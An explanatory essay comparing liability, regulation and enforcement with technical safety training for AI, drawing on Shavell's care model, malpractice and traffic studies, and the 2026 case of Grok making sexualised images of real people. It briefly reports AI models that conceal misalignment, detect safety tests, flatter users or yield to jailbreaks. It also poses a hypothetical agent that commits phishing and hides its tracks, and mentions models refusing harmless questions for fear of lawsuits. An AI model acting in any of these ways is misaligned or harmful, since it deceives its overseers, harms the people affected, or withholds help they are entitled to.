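# Legal and regulatory responses to AI harms compared with technical safety training

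## The claim, and how safety training and law each act on a developer

Artificial intelligence (AI) models can do visible harm, such as producing sexualised images of real people, and might one day help to cause a catastrophe whose damage no company could pay for. To reduce such harm, developers, the companies that train AI models and decide when to release them, use safety training (also called alignment training), which shapes a model's behaviour so that it refuses, avoids or does not seek harmful actions. Legislatures, courts and public authorities use law. They can make a developer pay for harm, require it to get permission before it releases a product, fine it, or order it to stop.

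Some people argue that legal tools are more reliable than safety training, because a company can neglect its own safety work more easily than it can ignore a court. Others answer that law is slow, mostly acts after the harm, and misses failures that are hard to see.

The claim that law beats safety training can mean two things, which are easily confused. The first is that law does more good than safety training, so anyone with limited money or political effort should put it into lawsuits, licences and enforcement ahead of training research. The second is that law works by making developers more careful about training, testing and withholding models. Law and safety training compete only in the first version. In the second, law does much of its good through safety training, and a lawsuit that did not change a developer's training or release decisions would achieve nothing beyond compensation.

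The legal scholar Gabriel Weil is among the strongest advocates of liability, meaning a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) calls it the most suitable policy tool for many of the most pressing AI risks, ranking it above detailed regulation and approval by an agency. Weil treats alignment research not as a rival to liability but as something liability would induce companies to pay for, along with changes in system design and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave before release).

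The first version still makes a substantive claim, because law can reduce harm without involving training. An authority can order a product off the market, bar children from using it, or forbid its use in hiring. If training works badly, such measures could account for most of the benefit. So the disagreement is partly about how well safety training works.

### How safety training works

A developer first trains a model to predict huge amounts of text, and that model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. In safety training, the developer writes down how the model should behave, often in a long document of rules and principles, and trains the model on examples of good answers. Next, people compare or grade the model's outputs, or a second AI model grades them against the written rules. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make outputs with high grades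 more likely. This is called reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, and developers repeat the cycle of output, grading and adjustment many times.

Before release, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and for ways around its safety training. It may also add filters, which are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Filters are not strictly training, since they do not change the model, but they serve the same purpose and the developer can update them much faster.

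*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of this process in much the same way and judges its results mixed. It reports that models still produce falsehoods, leak private information and yield to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the training. They also show sycophancy, flattering users and agreeing with them even when this harms them. Models sometimes recognise that they are being safety-tested, and sometimes conceal misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. These last two problems are worse for the case that training can stand alone, because either one makes a passed test weaker evidence that the model will behave well in use.

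The developer also controls its own safety training. It writes the rules, picks the graders, sets the pass mark and decides whether a disappointing test result should delay the launch. Kolt and colleagues object that many of these decisions are opaque and get little public scrutiny. Safety training is therefore only as thorough as the developer wants it to be, even where the technique is sound.

### Why a developer may do too little

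Developers have less incentive to prevent harm because other people bear much of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of someone using an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that appears nowhere in the developer's accounts. The incentive weakens further when the harm is spread thinly, comes late or is hard to trace to a source.

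Competition further weakens a developer's incentive to be safe, because one that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on economic models in which the value of arriving first has this effect. In one model it cites, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms advance under a shared risk of disaster. They race forever if the risk is low and never race if it is high, and keeping to a slower pace is harder when capabilities are hidden. Trout (2025) also points out, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, that a company doing safety research pays the costs up front, while much of the benefit goes to others.

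The profit motive can also favor safety. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build products on an AI model bear costs when it proves unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and the provider invests in safety to earn the higher fee. Competition among those businesses generally raises the investment. This seems right for cases like a bank that licenses a chatbot and does not want it to insult customers or invent interest rates. But the incentive depends on the injured party being the provider's customer, or at least someone that customer has to answer to. Weil makes the same distinction: users who are harmed can move to a competitor if they notice the harm and can switch easily, while a stranger whose identity was stolen with an AI system's help cannot, because they were never a customer.

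So the case for law is strongest for harm to outsiders and for harm that customers cannot detect, although courts may not detect the second kind either.

### What the law can do, and when

Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Product liability, which covers makers and sellers for harm from a defective product, mixes the two in proportions that vary between US states. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) reviews how US tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Negligence already covers these developers. Courts reserve strict liability mainly for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in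 populated areas, and hesitate to add to the list. As of 2024, the few courts that had considered whether software counts as a "product" had mostly decided that it does not, unless it is part of a physical object.

A developer can be negligent before it releases anything. In a hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues, researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages machines around the world. To decide whether the company took reasonable care, a court would look at safety statutes, expert opinion and industry practice, and perhaps at the company's own promises. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that companies which publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to safety standards strengthen the case that reasonable care means meeting those standards. This might reward companies for promising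 less, although the same paper holds that openness on balance reduces responsible developers' exposure to liability.

Liability compensates people only after harm has occurred, often long after. A claim can take several years or even decades to reach final judgment, and most viable claims settle first, which leaves later courts with little precedent to follow. If liability prevents harm, it does so through deterrence, which means people take more care beforehand because they expect penalties.

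Licensing acts before harm occurs. It requires official permission for an activity, and an authority can refuse, limit or withdraw that permission, as with prescription drugs in the United States. Weil objects to approval systems for AI because regulators would have to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones while experts still disagree about both, and because a company is no longer under pressure to improve once it has approval. The second objection is weaker if the authority can suspend the licence, since the company could still lose its permission to operate.

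Enforcement is action by a public authority against a breach of law, such as an investigation, an order, a fine or a lawsuit. In the United States the authority is often a state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who can sue companies on the public's behalf. When a statute requires certain safety tests, the authority can act against a company that skipped them even if no one has been hurt. The authority has to wait for an injury if that is all the law forbids.

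Reporting duties require a developer to tell an authority or the public about incidents, risks or test results. On their own, these duties do not prevent harm or compensate victims, but they provide evidence. Victims, courts and regulators can act only on what they know, and the company that built a model holds most of the records showing how it came to fail.

### A model of care

The economist Steven Shavell, of Harvard Law School, put the logic of these incentives into a few lines of algebra. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, considers someone who can spend money to make an accident less likely. For an AI developer, let x be its spending on precaution, which includes safety training and testing. Let p(x) be the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and H the harm if the accident happens. The best level of spending for everyone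 taken together is the x that minimises

x + p(x)H

which is the cost of precaution plus the expected harm. At that point one more dollar of precaution prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

A developer under strict liability minimises a different sum:

x + q p(x) min(H, A)

Here q is the chance that the developer has to pay once it has done harm, and A is its assets. A court cannot collect more than the developer has, so the formula uses min(H, A), the smaller of H and A. If the developer always has to pay and can always afford to, the two sums are identical, and self-interest leads it to the best level of precaution without any official telling it what that is. If q is below 1, or A is below H, the developer spends too little on precaution.

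An invented example shows how quickly the incentive drains away. Suppose a further round of training and testing costs $1m and cuts the chance of a $100m harm from 5% to 2%. Expected harm falls from $5m to $2m, a saving of $3m for $1m, so the developer ought to do it. What the developer itself saves depends on q and A:

| Chance of having to pay (q) | Developer's assets (A) | Its expected saving | Does it spend the $1m? |
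|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100m or more | $3m | Yes |
| 0.2 | $100m or more | $0.6m | No |
| 1 | $20m | $0.6m | No |
| 0.2 | $20m | $0.12m | No |

A one-in-five chance of having to pay weakens a developer's incentive as much as having only a fifth of the money needed to pay. The two problems need different policies. Better evidence, easier lawsuits or more active authorities can raise q, the chance of having to pay, while raising A, the developer's assets, takes something like compulsory insurance or a minimum level of capital.

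The table assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so it weighs the $1m cost of the precaution against its whole expected payment, not just the reduction in it. With q at 1 and assets of $20m, that payment is 5% of $20m, or $1m, and the developer breaks even. It takes the precaution if it has more than $20m, whereas under strict liability it would need more than $33.3m. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, proves more generally that injurers who are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they could owe, take too little care under either rule, but that the problem is less pronounced under negligence.

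This advantage holds only if the court can see the precaution and knows the developer should have taken it. Shavell (2005) notes in *Liability for Accidents* that the legal standard cannot include a component of care that courts cannot observe, and a negligence rule then gives no reason to provide it. This is a serious limit for safety training, because a court can check whether a developer ran a well-known test but will have far more trouble judging whether the graders were good or whether an odd result deserved another month of work. Weil expects courts to ask only whether a company used well-established alignment techniques and safety practices, and never whether it was reasonable to build the system at all.

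Strict liability reaches further, because the developer pays for harm even if a court would find that it took reasonable care. This gives it a reason to take precautions that no outsider could check, and to release fewer risky models. Weil helped to design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that moves towards strict liability. It would cover cases such as a user telling an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent turning to phishing and identity theft and hiding its tracks. The original developer would be liable for conduct that would be a tort if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. The victim would not have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken.

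The first version of the claim also assumes that p falls when x rises, because all of this works by changing x. Where nobody yet knows how to train a failure out of a model, p barely falls as x rises, and no amount of legal pressure will make the model much safer through training. The law can still reduce harm in such cases by making the developer withhold the model or restrict who uses it.

### Liability or regulation

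Legal instruments have different weaknesses. The best-known account of them, Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), compares lawsuits after harm with safety rules set in advance. It predates modern AI by decades and does not compare law with anything like safety training. Shavell names four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

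People usually know more than regulators about the risks they create, which favours liability over regulation. If I chop down a tree in my garden, to use one of Shavell's examples, I know far more than any official about the chance of it landing on my neighbour's garage, so it makes sense to let me choose my own precautions and pay if I get it wrong. Developers likewise know more about their models than regulators do, but the case for liability also depends on their knowing how large the risk is, and with frontier models they may not. In an extension of the 1983 model, Shavell allows for parties who misjudge the danger. Those who underestimate it take even less care than the threat of damages would otherwise lead them to take, and a better-informed regulator can correct them. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, counts overconfidence among the distortions in the frontier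 AI industry.

The case for regulation over liability is stronger when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. Shavell imagines a utility with $100m in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The utility can lose only its assets, which are worth much less than what its neighbours could lose. How far this applies to AI depends on the harm. The largest developers could pay for most injuries to individuals many times over, but most companies could not pay in full for a catastrophe with thousands of deaths. To get around this limit, Weil has proposed awarding punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation, in smaller cases.

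Regulation also has an advantage when those who cause harm can escape being sued, and for many AI harms this looks like the bigger gap in liability. In Shavell's examples from health and the environment, a man with lung cancer cannot tell whether his workplace, medical X-rays or chance is to blame, or the harm is so dispersed that no single victim finds it worth suing. Van der Merwe and colleagues give an AI equivalent in which a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank login and the victim never learns that AI was involved, let alone which company's. If a regulator knows which safeguard to require and can require it beforehand, it does not need to work out who caused the harm.

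Regulation requires spending on inspectors and paperwork every year, even where no harm would have occurred, while lawsuits cost nothing until somebody is hurt. Once a lawsuit starts, however, it is expensive. Shavell cites estimates of a dollar or more in administrative costs for every dollar that a victim receives. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, similarly reports that roughly half of what US tort litigation awards reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Ball sees a vital role for tort law in AI generally but doubts that it should dominate the governance of frontier development. High costs are easier to justify if the lawsuits also prevent accidents, which is an empirical question.

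Shavell concludes that using liability and regulation together is usually best, and a numerical example in the 1983 paper illustrates when it is not. The parties could each cause harm of between $10,000 and $100,000, and a regulator who cannot tell them apart would require each to spend $86.12 on care. If the parties have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of suit, liability alone does better than that rule, and liability with a laxer minimum of $70 does better still. If they have $60,000 and face a 50% chance, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make anyone exceed the regulatory minimum, so the best minimum is again $86.12 and liability adds nothing. For frontier AI, van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation if they could have only one of the two. They see tort law as a way to fill the gap until regulation arrives and to back it up afterwards.

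## Whether the threat of lawsuits makes people more careful

In Shavell's model, a developer spends more on precaution when it expects to pay more for accidents. Courts have decided too few claims against AI developers for anyone to measure whether this happens. But doctors and drivers have faced the threat of lawsuits for decades, and US states have changed the liability rules for them at different times, so economists can compare states.

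The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose a state limits what injured patients can collect, and surgical complications there rise from 10 to 13 per 1,000 operations, while in states that left the law alone they rise from 10 to 12. Researchers attribute only the extra 1 per 1,000 to the new limit, because they assume the other 2 would have occurred without it. This accounts for nationwide trends and for lasting differences between states. The estimate is wrong if something else changed in the reforming states at about the same time, such as the way hospitals record complications, or if complication rates in those states were already following a different trend.

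### Hospitals after damage caps

Many US states cap non-economic damages, which compensate for pain and suffering rather than lost wages or medical bills. A cap makes losing a malpractice case cheaper but doesn't change what counts as malpractice. If the threat of lawsuits keeps hospitals careful, patients should suffer more harm after a cap takes effect.

*The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black) found that the threat of lawsuits makes hospitals more careful. It used hospital records from 1999 to 2010 to compare five states that capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with 26 that did not. It combined 22 indicators of preventable harm because each kind of harm is too rare to show much alone. In the 2020 version, as reported in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022), preventable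 harm rose by 16% after the caps, while malpractice payouts per physician fell by 31%. That would be a strong response, with harm rising about half a percent for each percent cut in payouts. An earlier draft put the rise in harm at 10% to 15%, according to the Jotwell review *Big Data and Deterrence* (Engstrom, 2015). The rise was gradual, and deaths did not increase.

The standard formulas for statistical error are unreliable with only five states. In a 2015 draft, Zabinski and Black instead used randomisation inference, in which researchers repeatedly assign the reform to states at random and see how often chance produces an effect as large as the one observed. They concede that something other than the caps may have changed in those five states, and this method does not address that problem. The mix of patients may also have shifted. If surgeons take on riskier patients once lawsuits cost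 less, complications per operation can rise even though nobody has become less careful.

Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, used the same basic method over a longer period, 1979 to 2005, which includes the many caps states adopted in the 1980s. They found that caps had almost no effect, but that a different reform, shown in the last column below, had a large one.

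| Measure of poor care | Change after a damage cap | Upper end of the 95% confidence interval | Change after a national standard of care, in states where care was worse than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | +0.8% | +6.6% | −7.6% |
| Avoidable hospital admissions | +0.3% | +4.9% | −47.4% |
| Severe tears in childbirth | −2.2% | +5.7% | −12.6% |
| Preventable complications of delivery | −1.2% | +6.9% | −40.3% |

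States once judged doctors by the customary practice of their own locality. About 14 states switched to a national standard, which required better care from doctors in states where care was worse than average and, if anything, allowed worse care in states where it was better. Care improved where the standard rose and did not clearly worsen where it fell. The size of the improvement is much less certain because the estimates depend on the method. With further controls and allowance for each state's own trend, the estimated fall in avoidable hospital admissions shrinks from 47% to 22%, while the estimated fall in severe tears during childbirth more than doubles. Some of the improvement might also have happened without the change in law, since states with unusually bad figures tend to move back towards the average, although Frakes and Jena saw no sign of this before the law changed.

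They attribute the contrast to how courts define negligence in medicine. Courts mostly ask whether a doctor did what doctors customarily do, so a doctor who follows custom has little to fear from a lawsuit, however large the damages. A higher standard requires that doctor to practice differently.

The two studies only partly conflict. Neither finds more deaths after damage caps, and the increase Zabinski and Black find is in non-fatal mistakes, many of which Frakes and Jena did not measure. But Frakes and Jena did measure injuries in childbirth, and a 16% rise in those is well outside their range.

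Reviews of the wider literature tend to find little or no effect. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 findings on malpractice reforms and concluded that caps generally do not make patients worse off, though they warn that a null result can mean either no effect or too little data to detect one. Few of the studies correct for a bias that arises when states adopt a law in different years, because an early adopter can serve as the comparison for a later one while its own law is still taking effect. The Kentucky Hospital Association, which has an interest in the answer, funded the review.

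Needleman, who argues for reforming California's cap, interprets the null results as a sign that weaker liability worsens care, because the estimates were consistent with that effect in all but one of the studies of reforms that weakened liability in an earlier review. This is hard to reconcile with Frakes and Jena, whose estimates fall on both sides of zero. On balance, weaker liability probably leads to somewhat more non-fatal mistakes, and 16% looks like the high end.

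It is a little surprising that caps have any effect. Engstrom notes that only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and that one in six valid claims gets nothing. Shavell's q, the chance of having to pay, is therefore below 2% for a negligent injury. When a claim does succeed, insurance usually pays, and premiums rarely depend on the individual doctor's record.

US military doctors are immune from malpractice suits when they treat active-duty patients on a base. Courtemanche and Garuccio describe studies by Frakes and Gruber in which this immunity reduced diagnostic procedures and hospital spending, with no detectable effect on the health outcomes of births. So some of what doctors do under threat of a lawsuit may protect them more than their patients. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to train a model to refuse harmless medical or legal questions for fear of being sued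 over the answers.

### Drivers under no-fault insurance

Ordinarily, a driver who carelessly injures someone is liable. By 1975, 16 US states had moved to no-fault systems, in which each driver's own insurer pays for that driver's injuries no matter who caused the accident. Victims in these systems can sue only if their losses or injuries pass a threshold.

Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Most no-fault states made insurance compulsory when they adopted no-fault, so a simple comparison would mix the effects of the two policies. To separate them, Cohen and Dehejia kept only the states and years with compulsory insurance or no-fault, and compared places that mostly required insurance but differed in how far drivers were liable. No-fault raised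 traffic deaths by about 6%, or 2,400 to 3,200 more deaths a year if it applied nationwide.

States did not seem to adopt no-fault in response to a recent jump in deaths, which would have made the comparison less reliable. Deaths were also higher where the threshold for suing was higher, as one would expect if liability affects how carefully people drive. But when Cohen and Dehejia looked only at a four-year window around each change of law, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant, which they attribute to the smaller sample. The 6% estimate therefore relies on comparisons over longer periods, when other changes, such as new seat-belt laws, were more likely to affect the results.

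Researchers disagree on the answer. In *Does Tort Deter?*, van Rooij and Brownlee (2021) count six studies, including Cohen and Dehejia's, that found between 2% and 15% more fatal accidents under no-fault insurance, and five that found no effect. Cohen and Dehejia object that earlier studies failed to separate the effects of no-fault from those of compulsory insurance. That objection does not by itself discredit a later study by Heaton and Helland, which covered the widest range of accident types and found no effect on accident rates.

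Insurance seems to make drivers less careful too. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raises traffic deaths by about 2%. They looked at drivers who bought insurance only because a new law required it, which avoids comparing cautious people who always buy it with reckless people who never do. The estimate assumes that such laws affect deaths only by getting more people insured. They may also scare the remaining uninsured into driving more carefully, in which case the true effect would be larger. *On the Road Again*, a study of US states from 1982 to 2006, similarly links higher minimum coverage requirements to more traffic deaths.

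Van Rooij and Brownlee consider the evidence clear only for company directors. Directors can buy insurance against lawsuits from their own shareholders, and in seven studies insured directors took more risks, for example by overpaying for other companies. Insurers charged riskier clients more but did little to restrain them. Even so, the insurance may not have caused the risk-taking, because directors who plan a risky deal have more reason to buy it.

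### Lawsuits and new products

A company can also respond to the threat of lawsuits by not making the product. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a surge in liability risk for US companies that supplied polymers to makers of medical implants. Innovation in implants fell sharply compared with fields the surge did not affect, but the suppliers' own patenting in polymers showed no significant change. A likely reason is that a large plastics company loses little revenue when it stops selling to implant makers, who cannot do without the material.

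Galasso and Luo can treat the shock as largely unrelated to how promising implant research was at the time, because it hit the suppliers. That assumption would fail if the injuries behind the lawsuits also discouraged doctors and patients from using implants, since innovation would then have fallen whatever the suppliers did.

Their later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), matches lawsuits against leading medical device companies with the products those companies launched. Companies facing a lawsuit introduced fewer new products, as did their competitors in the same category of device. Launches in other categories did not fall, and companies did not patent less, so research continued but less of it reached the market in the categories with lawsuits. Cause and effect are harder to separate here, because lawsuits cluster where devices have gone wrong, and companies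 might have launched fewer products there anyway.

Neither paper settles whether patients lost out. A device that never appears might have saved lives or injured people, and we can't tell which from a count of patents or launches. The same is true of AI models that developers hold back. If a model might help someone build a weapon, holding it back could be exactly what the law is meant to achieve. But the implant case suggests that the loss can fall on someone other than the company avoiding lawsuits. A developer worried about lawsuits over medical advice might bar hospitals' software suppliers from using its model and continue its own research much as before.

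### How much carries over to AI developers

In some ways AI developers should respond to liability more than doctors or drivers do. A careless driver may die in a crash, and a doctor has to face the patient, so both have strong reasons to take care even without the threat of a lawsuit. A developer's staff rarely meet the people a model harms. A developer is also likely to be sued repeatedly, because millions of people use the same model and one flaw can produce many claims. The developer can also fix that flaw for all users at once.

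If insurers come to cover AI developers, experience with insuring doctors and company directors suggests that insurance will do little for safety unless premiums depend on what the developer does. To set such premiums, insurers need accident counts like those that hospitals and the police keep. Comparable figures exist for driverless cars, but nobody has a count of conversations in which a chatbot's flattery made someone's illness worse.

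The shortage of past claims also matters because deterrence may depend on how likely punishment is. Van Rooij and Brownlee report that in research on crime, the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, and punishment starts to deter only once its probability reaches somewhere between 25% and 40%, depending on the crime. In a laboratory game they describe, damages equal to the harm were not enough to keep students cooperating, which took either a high chance of having to pay or triple damages. This is weak evidence for predicting what a company with a large legal department will do, but it suggests that a few huge verdicts might achieve less than a steady flow of ordinary claims. However, developers may overestimate the risk while there are so few cases to learn from, and doctors seem to respond more to the risk they perceive than to the real one.

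AI products also change much faster than medicine or driving. Zabinski and Black found that safety declined gradually over several years, but an AI developer may replace a model several times before a court rules on it. A ruling on a flaw specific to one model may then come too late to matter, though a judgment can still influence later models if it concerns a lasting practice, such as testing for known dangers.

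The unclear standard of care is probably the biggest difference. If courts judge AI developers by industry practice, as they largely do with doctors, then developers collectively set their own standard, and Frakes and Jena's results suggest that larger damages would not change much. Their results are more encouraging for laws that specify which tests or safeguards a developer must use, at least for companies that lag behind the rest. But writing such laws requires knowing which safeguards work, and in medicine the better practice already existed in other states. The medical and motoring studies also provide little evidence about strict liability, the rule that Weil's Rhode Island bill moves towards, because the lawsuits in them were mostly about negligence.

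## How regulators responded to Grok's sexualized images

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social media platform X. In January 2026, its safeguards lagged behind those of other AI developers. Grok has a public account on X that replies to users' posts. In late December 2025, it gained a feature that edits photographs on request, and users began asking it to undress real women and children. The account posted the results publicly, so people could see the harm without special expertise.

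### How many images

Grok's account posted an estimated 1.8 million to 3 million sexualised images in about ten days, according to two separate counts reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). For the lower count, the New York Times found that the account posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. It used one AI model to find images containing women and another to find sexual images among 525,000 of these posted images, then checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women, which gives 1.8 million.

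The higher count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that Musk sued in 2023 over its research on X. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of these, or 65%, were sexualised images of men, women or children, which scales up to 3 million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

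Much of the gap comes from different definitions. The Center counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualized, while the Times counted only women and aimed to be conservative. Sampling error has little effect on the 3 million figure, but the estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so sampling error alone could put the total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Both counts are based on what an image shows, so they don't establish whether the person in it had consented. They also exclude images that users made privately in Grok's app and on its website.

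### What governments and xAI did

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X a week after the feature launched. By the time it opened a formal case, Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok, according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material).

| Date in 2026 | Governments and regulators | X and xAI |
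|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X | |
| 8–9 January | | X limits Grok's image tools on the platform to paying users |
| By 12 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | X announces that Grok's account will stop editing real people into revealing clothing |
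| 16 January | California sends xAI a cease-and-desist letter | |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens formal proceedings against X | |
| 3 February | The UK Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, opens an investigation | |

Conger and colleagues report that the limit to paying users cut the number of images sharply, but it did not stop the undressing. Futurism noted that subscribers could continue as before and that the web version of Grok still made explicit images for free. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes the stricter change of 14 January. Grok's account on X would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing for any user in any country. Grok would also block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or similar clothing wherever such images are illegal.

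About a week later, journalists found that the account was refusing most bikini requests but still producing images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Conger and colleagues found that the private app and website still allowed sexual content. X was also slow to remove what Grok had already posted. According to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*, 29 of the 101 images of children in the Center's sample were still public on 15 January.

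The January changes reduced the large number of Grok's sexualised images on X, but none of the later reports measures how often a determined user could still get one. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit images still on the Grok platform. Hosting old images is a different failure from making new ones. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters findings that Grok still made sexualised images when users said outright that the subjects had not consented, but gives neither the date of the test nor the number of attempts. Digital Policy Alert reports that Ofcom announced its own audit for February and March, using accounts and devices under its control.

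### Where the cases stand

Neither Ofcom nor the European Commission has decided its case. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator was still gathering evidence in October and had not yet issued the provisional notice that must come before a final decision. Ofcom had also found that users could see some pornography on X without proving they were adults, a problem not directly connected to the Grok reports. X fixed this immediately when Ofcom raised it, without a fine or formal finding, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside to concentrate on illegal content.

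Ofcom's case covers X but not xAI, which Ofcom decided in February was outside its jurisdiction. The duties at issue apply to services where users come across each other's content, so they largely don't cover images that someone makes privately in the Grok app.

The European Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, and whether X sent it a special risk report beforehand (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The evidence against X on this point looks strong. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

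The Grok case complicates the idea that regulation acts before harm and liability only afterwards. EU law already required X to identify such risks in advance, and IT-Online reports that the Commission asked X about Grok on 19 September 2025, more than three months before users posted large numbers of sexualized images on X. But X wrote its own risk assessments and could leave Grok out of them.

Cases like these often take years. The Commission opened an earlier case against X in December 2023 and fined it €120m two years later for violations unrelated to Grok, including misleading blue checkmarks. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and the US Justice Department now supports the company, according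 to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18m or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The EU's Digital Services Act caps fines at 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Actual fines can be far smaller. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* mentions a £1m fine from Ofcom for poor age checks on pornography. A closer precedent for Grok is the Commission's €200m fine against the shopping platform Temu, whose risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service, as Sarah K (2026) describes in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*.

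### Blocking a service

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within two weeks of the feature's launch. A government that blocks a service doesn't have to work out which safeguard failed or collect money from a foreign company, but its citizens also lose the service's harmless uses.

British law makes blocking much harder. Ofcom has to persuade a court to order internet providers to block a site, or advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from it. Griffiths, who runs online safety at Ofcom, explains in a letter to a House of Lords committee (*Online Safety Act*, 2026) that Ofcom can start this process only while a site is still breaching its duties. Even an interim order needs about as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggests that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order urgent temporary measures itself.

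Because blocking requires a continuing breach, a company that fixes a fault quickly escapes it, however bad the breach was, although the company can still be fined. The threat of blocking therefore gives companies a strong reason to fix a problem once regulators notice it, but a much weaker reason to prevent it. Fines are meant to fill that gap, but Griffiths says they are hard to collect from overseas sites with no assets in Britain. When Shavell's model is applied to a foreign company, only the assets that the authority can reach count.

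### Why xAI changed Grok

xAI had commercial reasons to leave the feature alone. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the platform had just had its highest engagement ever, though without mentioning the images. French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle links to. So outside pressure probably mattered, and it could have come from regulators, blocked markets, an angry public or the app stores.

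The timing of X's limits does little to separate these explanations. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's account on "lapses in safeguards" as early as 3 January, although a chatbot's output is poor evidence of its owner's plans. By 6 January governments around the world were objecting (Chan, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*). X introduced the paid-only limit a few days after Ofcom first contacted it and before Ofcom opened a formal case. The stricter limits came two days after that case opened, on the same day as California's investigation and soon after the two blocks.

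xAI applied one of its two restrictions only where the images are illegal, which is hard to explain except as a response to law. It applied the other everywhere, including in countries that had made no threats. Public anger or fear of further blocks better explains the global restriction, though a single rule may simply have been easier to run.

App-store pressure is the least supported explanation. If Apple or Google had threatened to remove Grok, xAI would have had good reason to restrict the Grok app, but Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says the app reportedly still undressed people after 14 January. This isn't conclusive, because the stores also carry the X app.

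Public anger probably did most to bring about the first limit, and the legal threat helped to shape the second. The anger and the legal threat were never independent, because regulators had an unusually easy case to start. The images were public, they numbered in the millions, and few people were willing to defend them.

### A fix that already existed

The remedy was technical, and because xAI could make the changes within days, they were probably filters or rules for Grok's account rather than a retrained model. Neither kind of safeguard was new. A legal complaint that Vergnolle cites accuses xAI of failing to adopt "industry-standard guardrails". The Times's count of sexualised images is more direct evidence that the tools existed. It used two models, apparently an open-source object detector and OpenAI's moderation tool, since the article links to both. xAI could have run similar checks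 on every image before Grok's account posted it.

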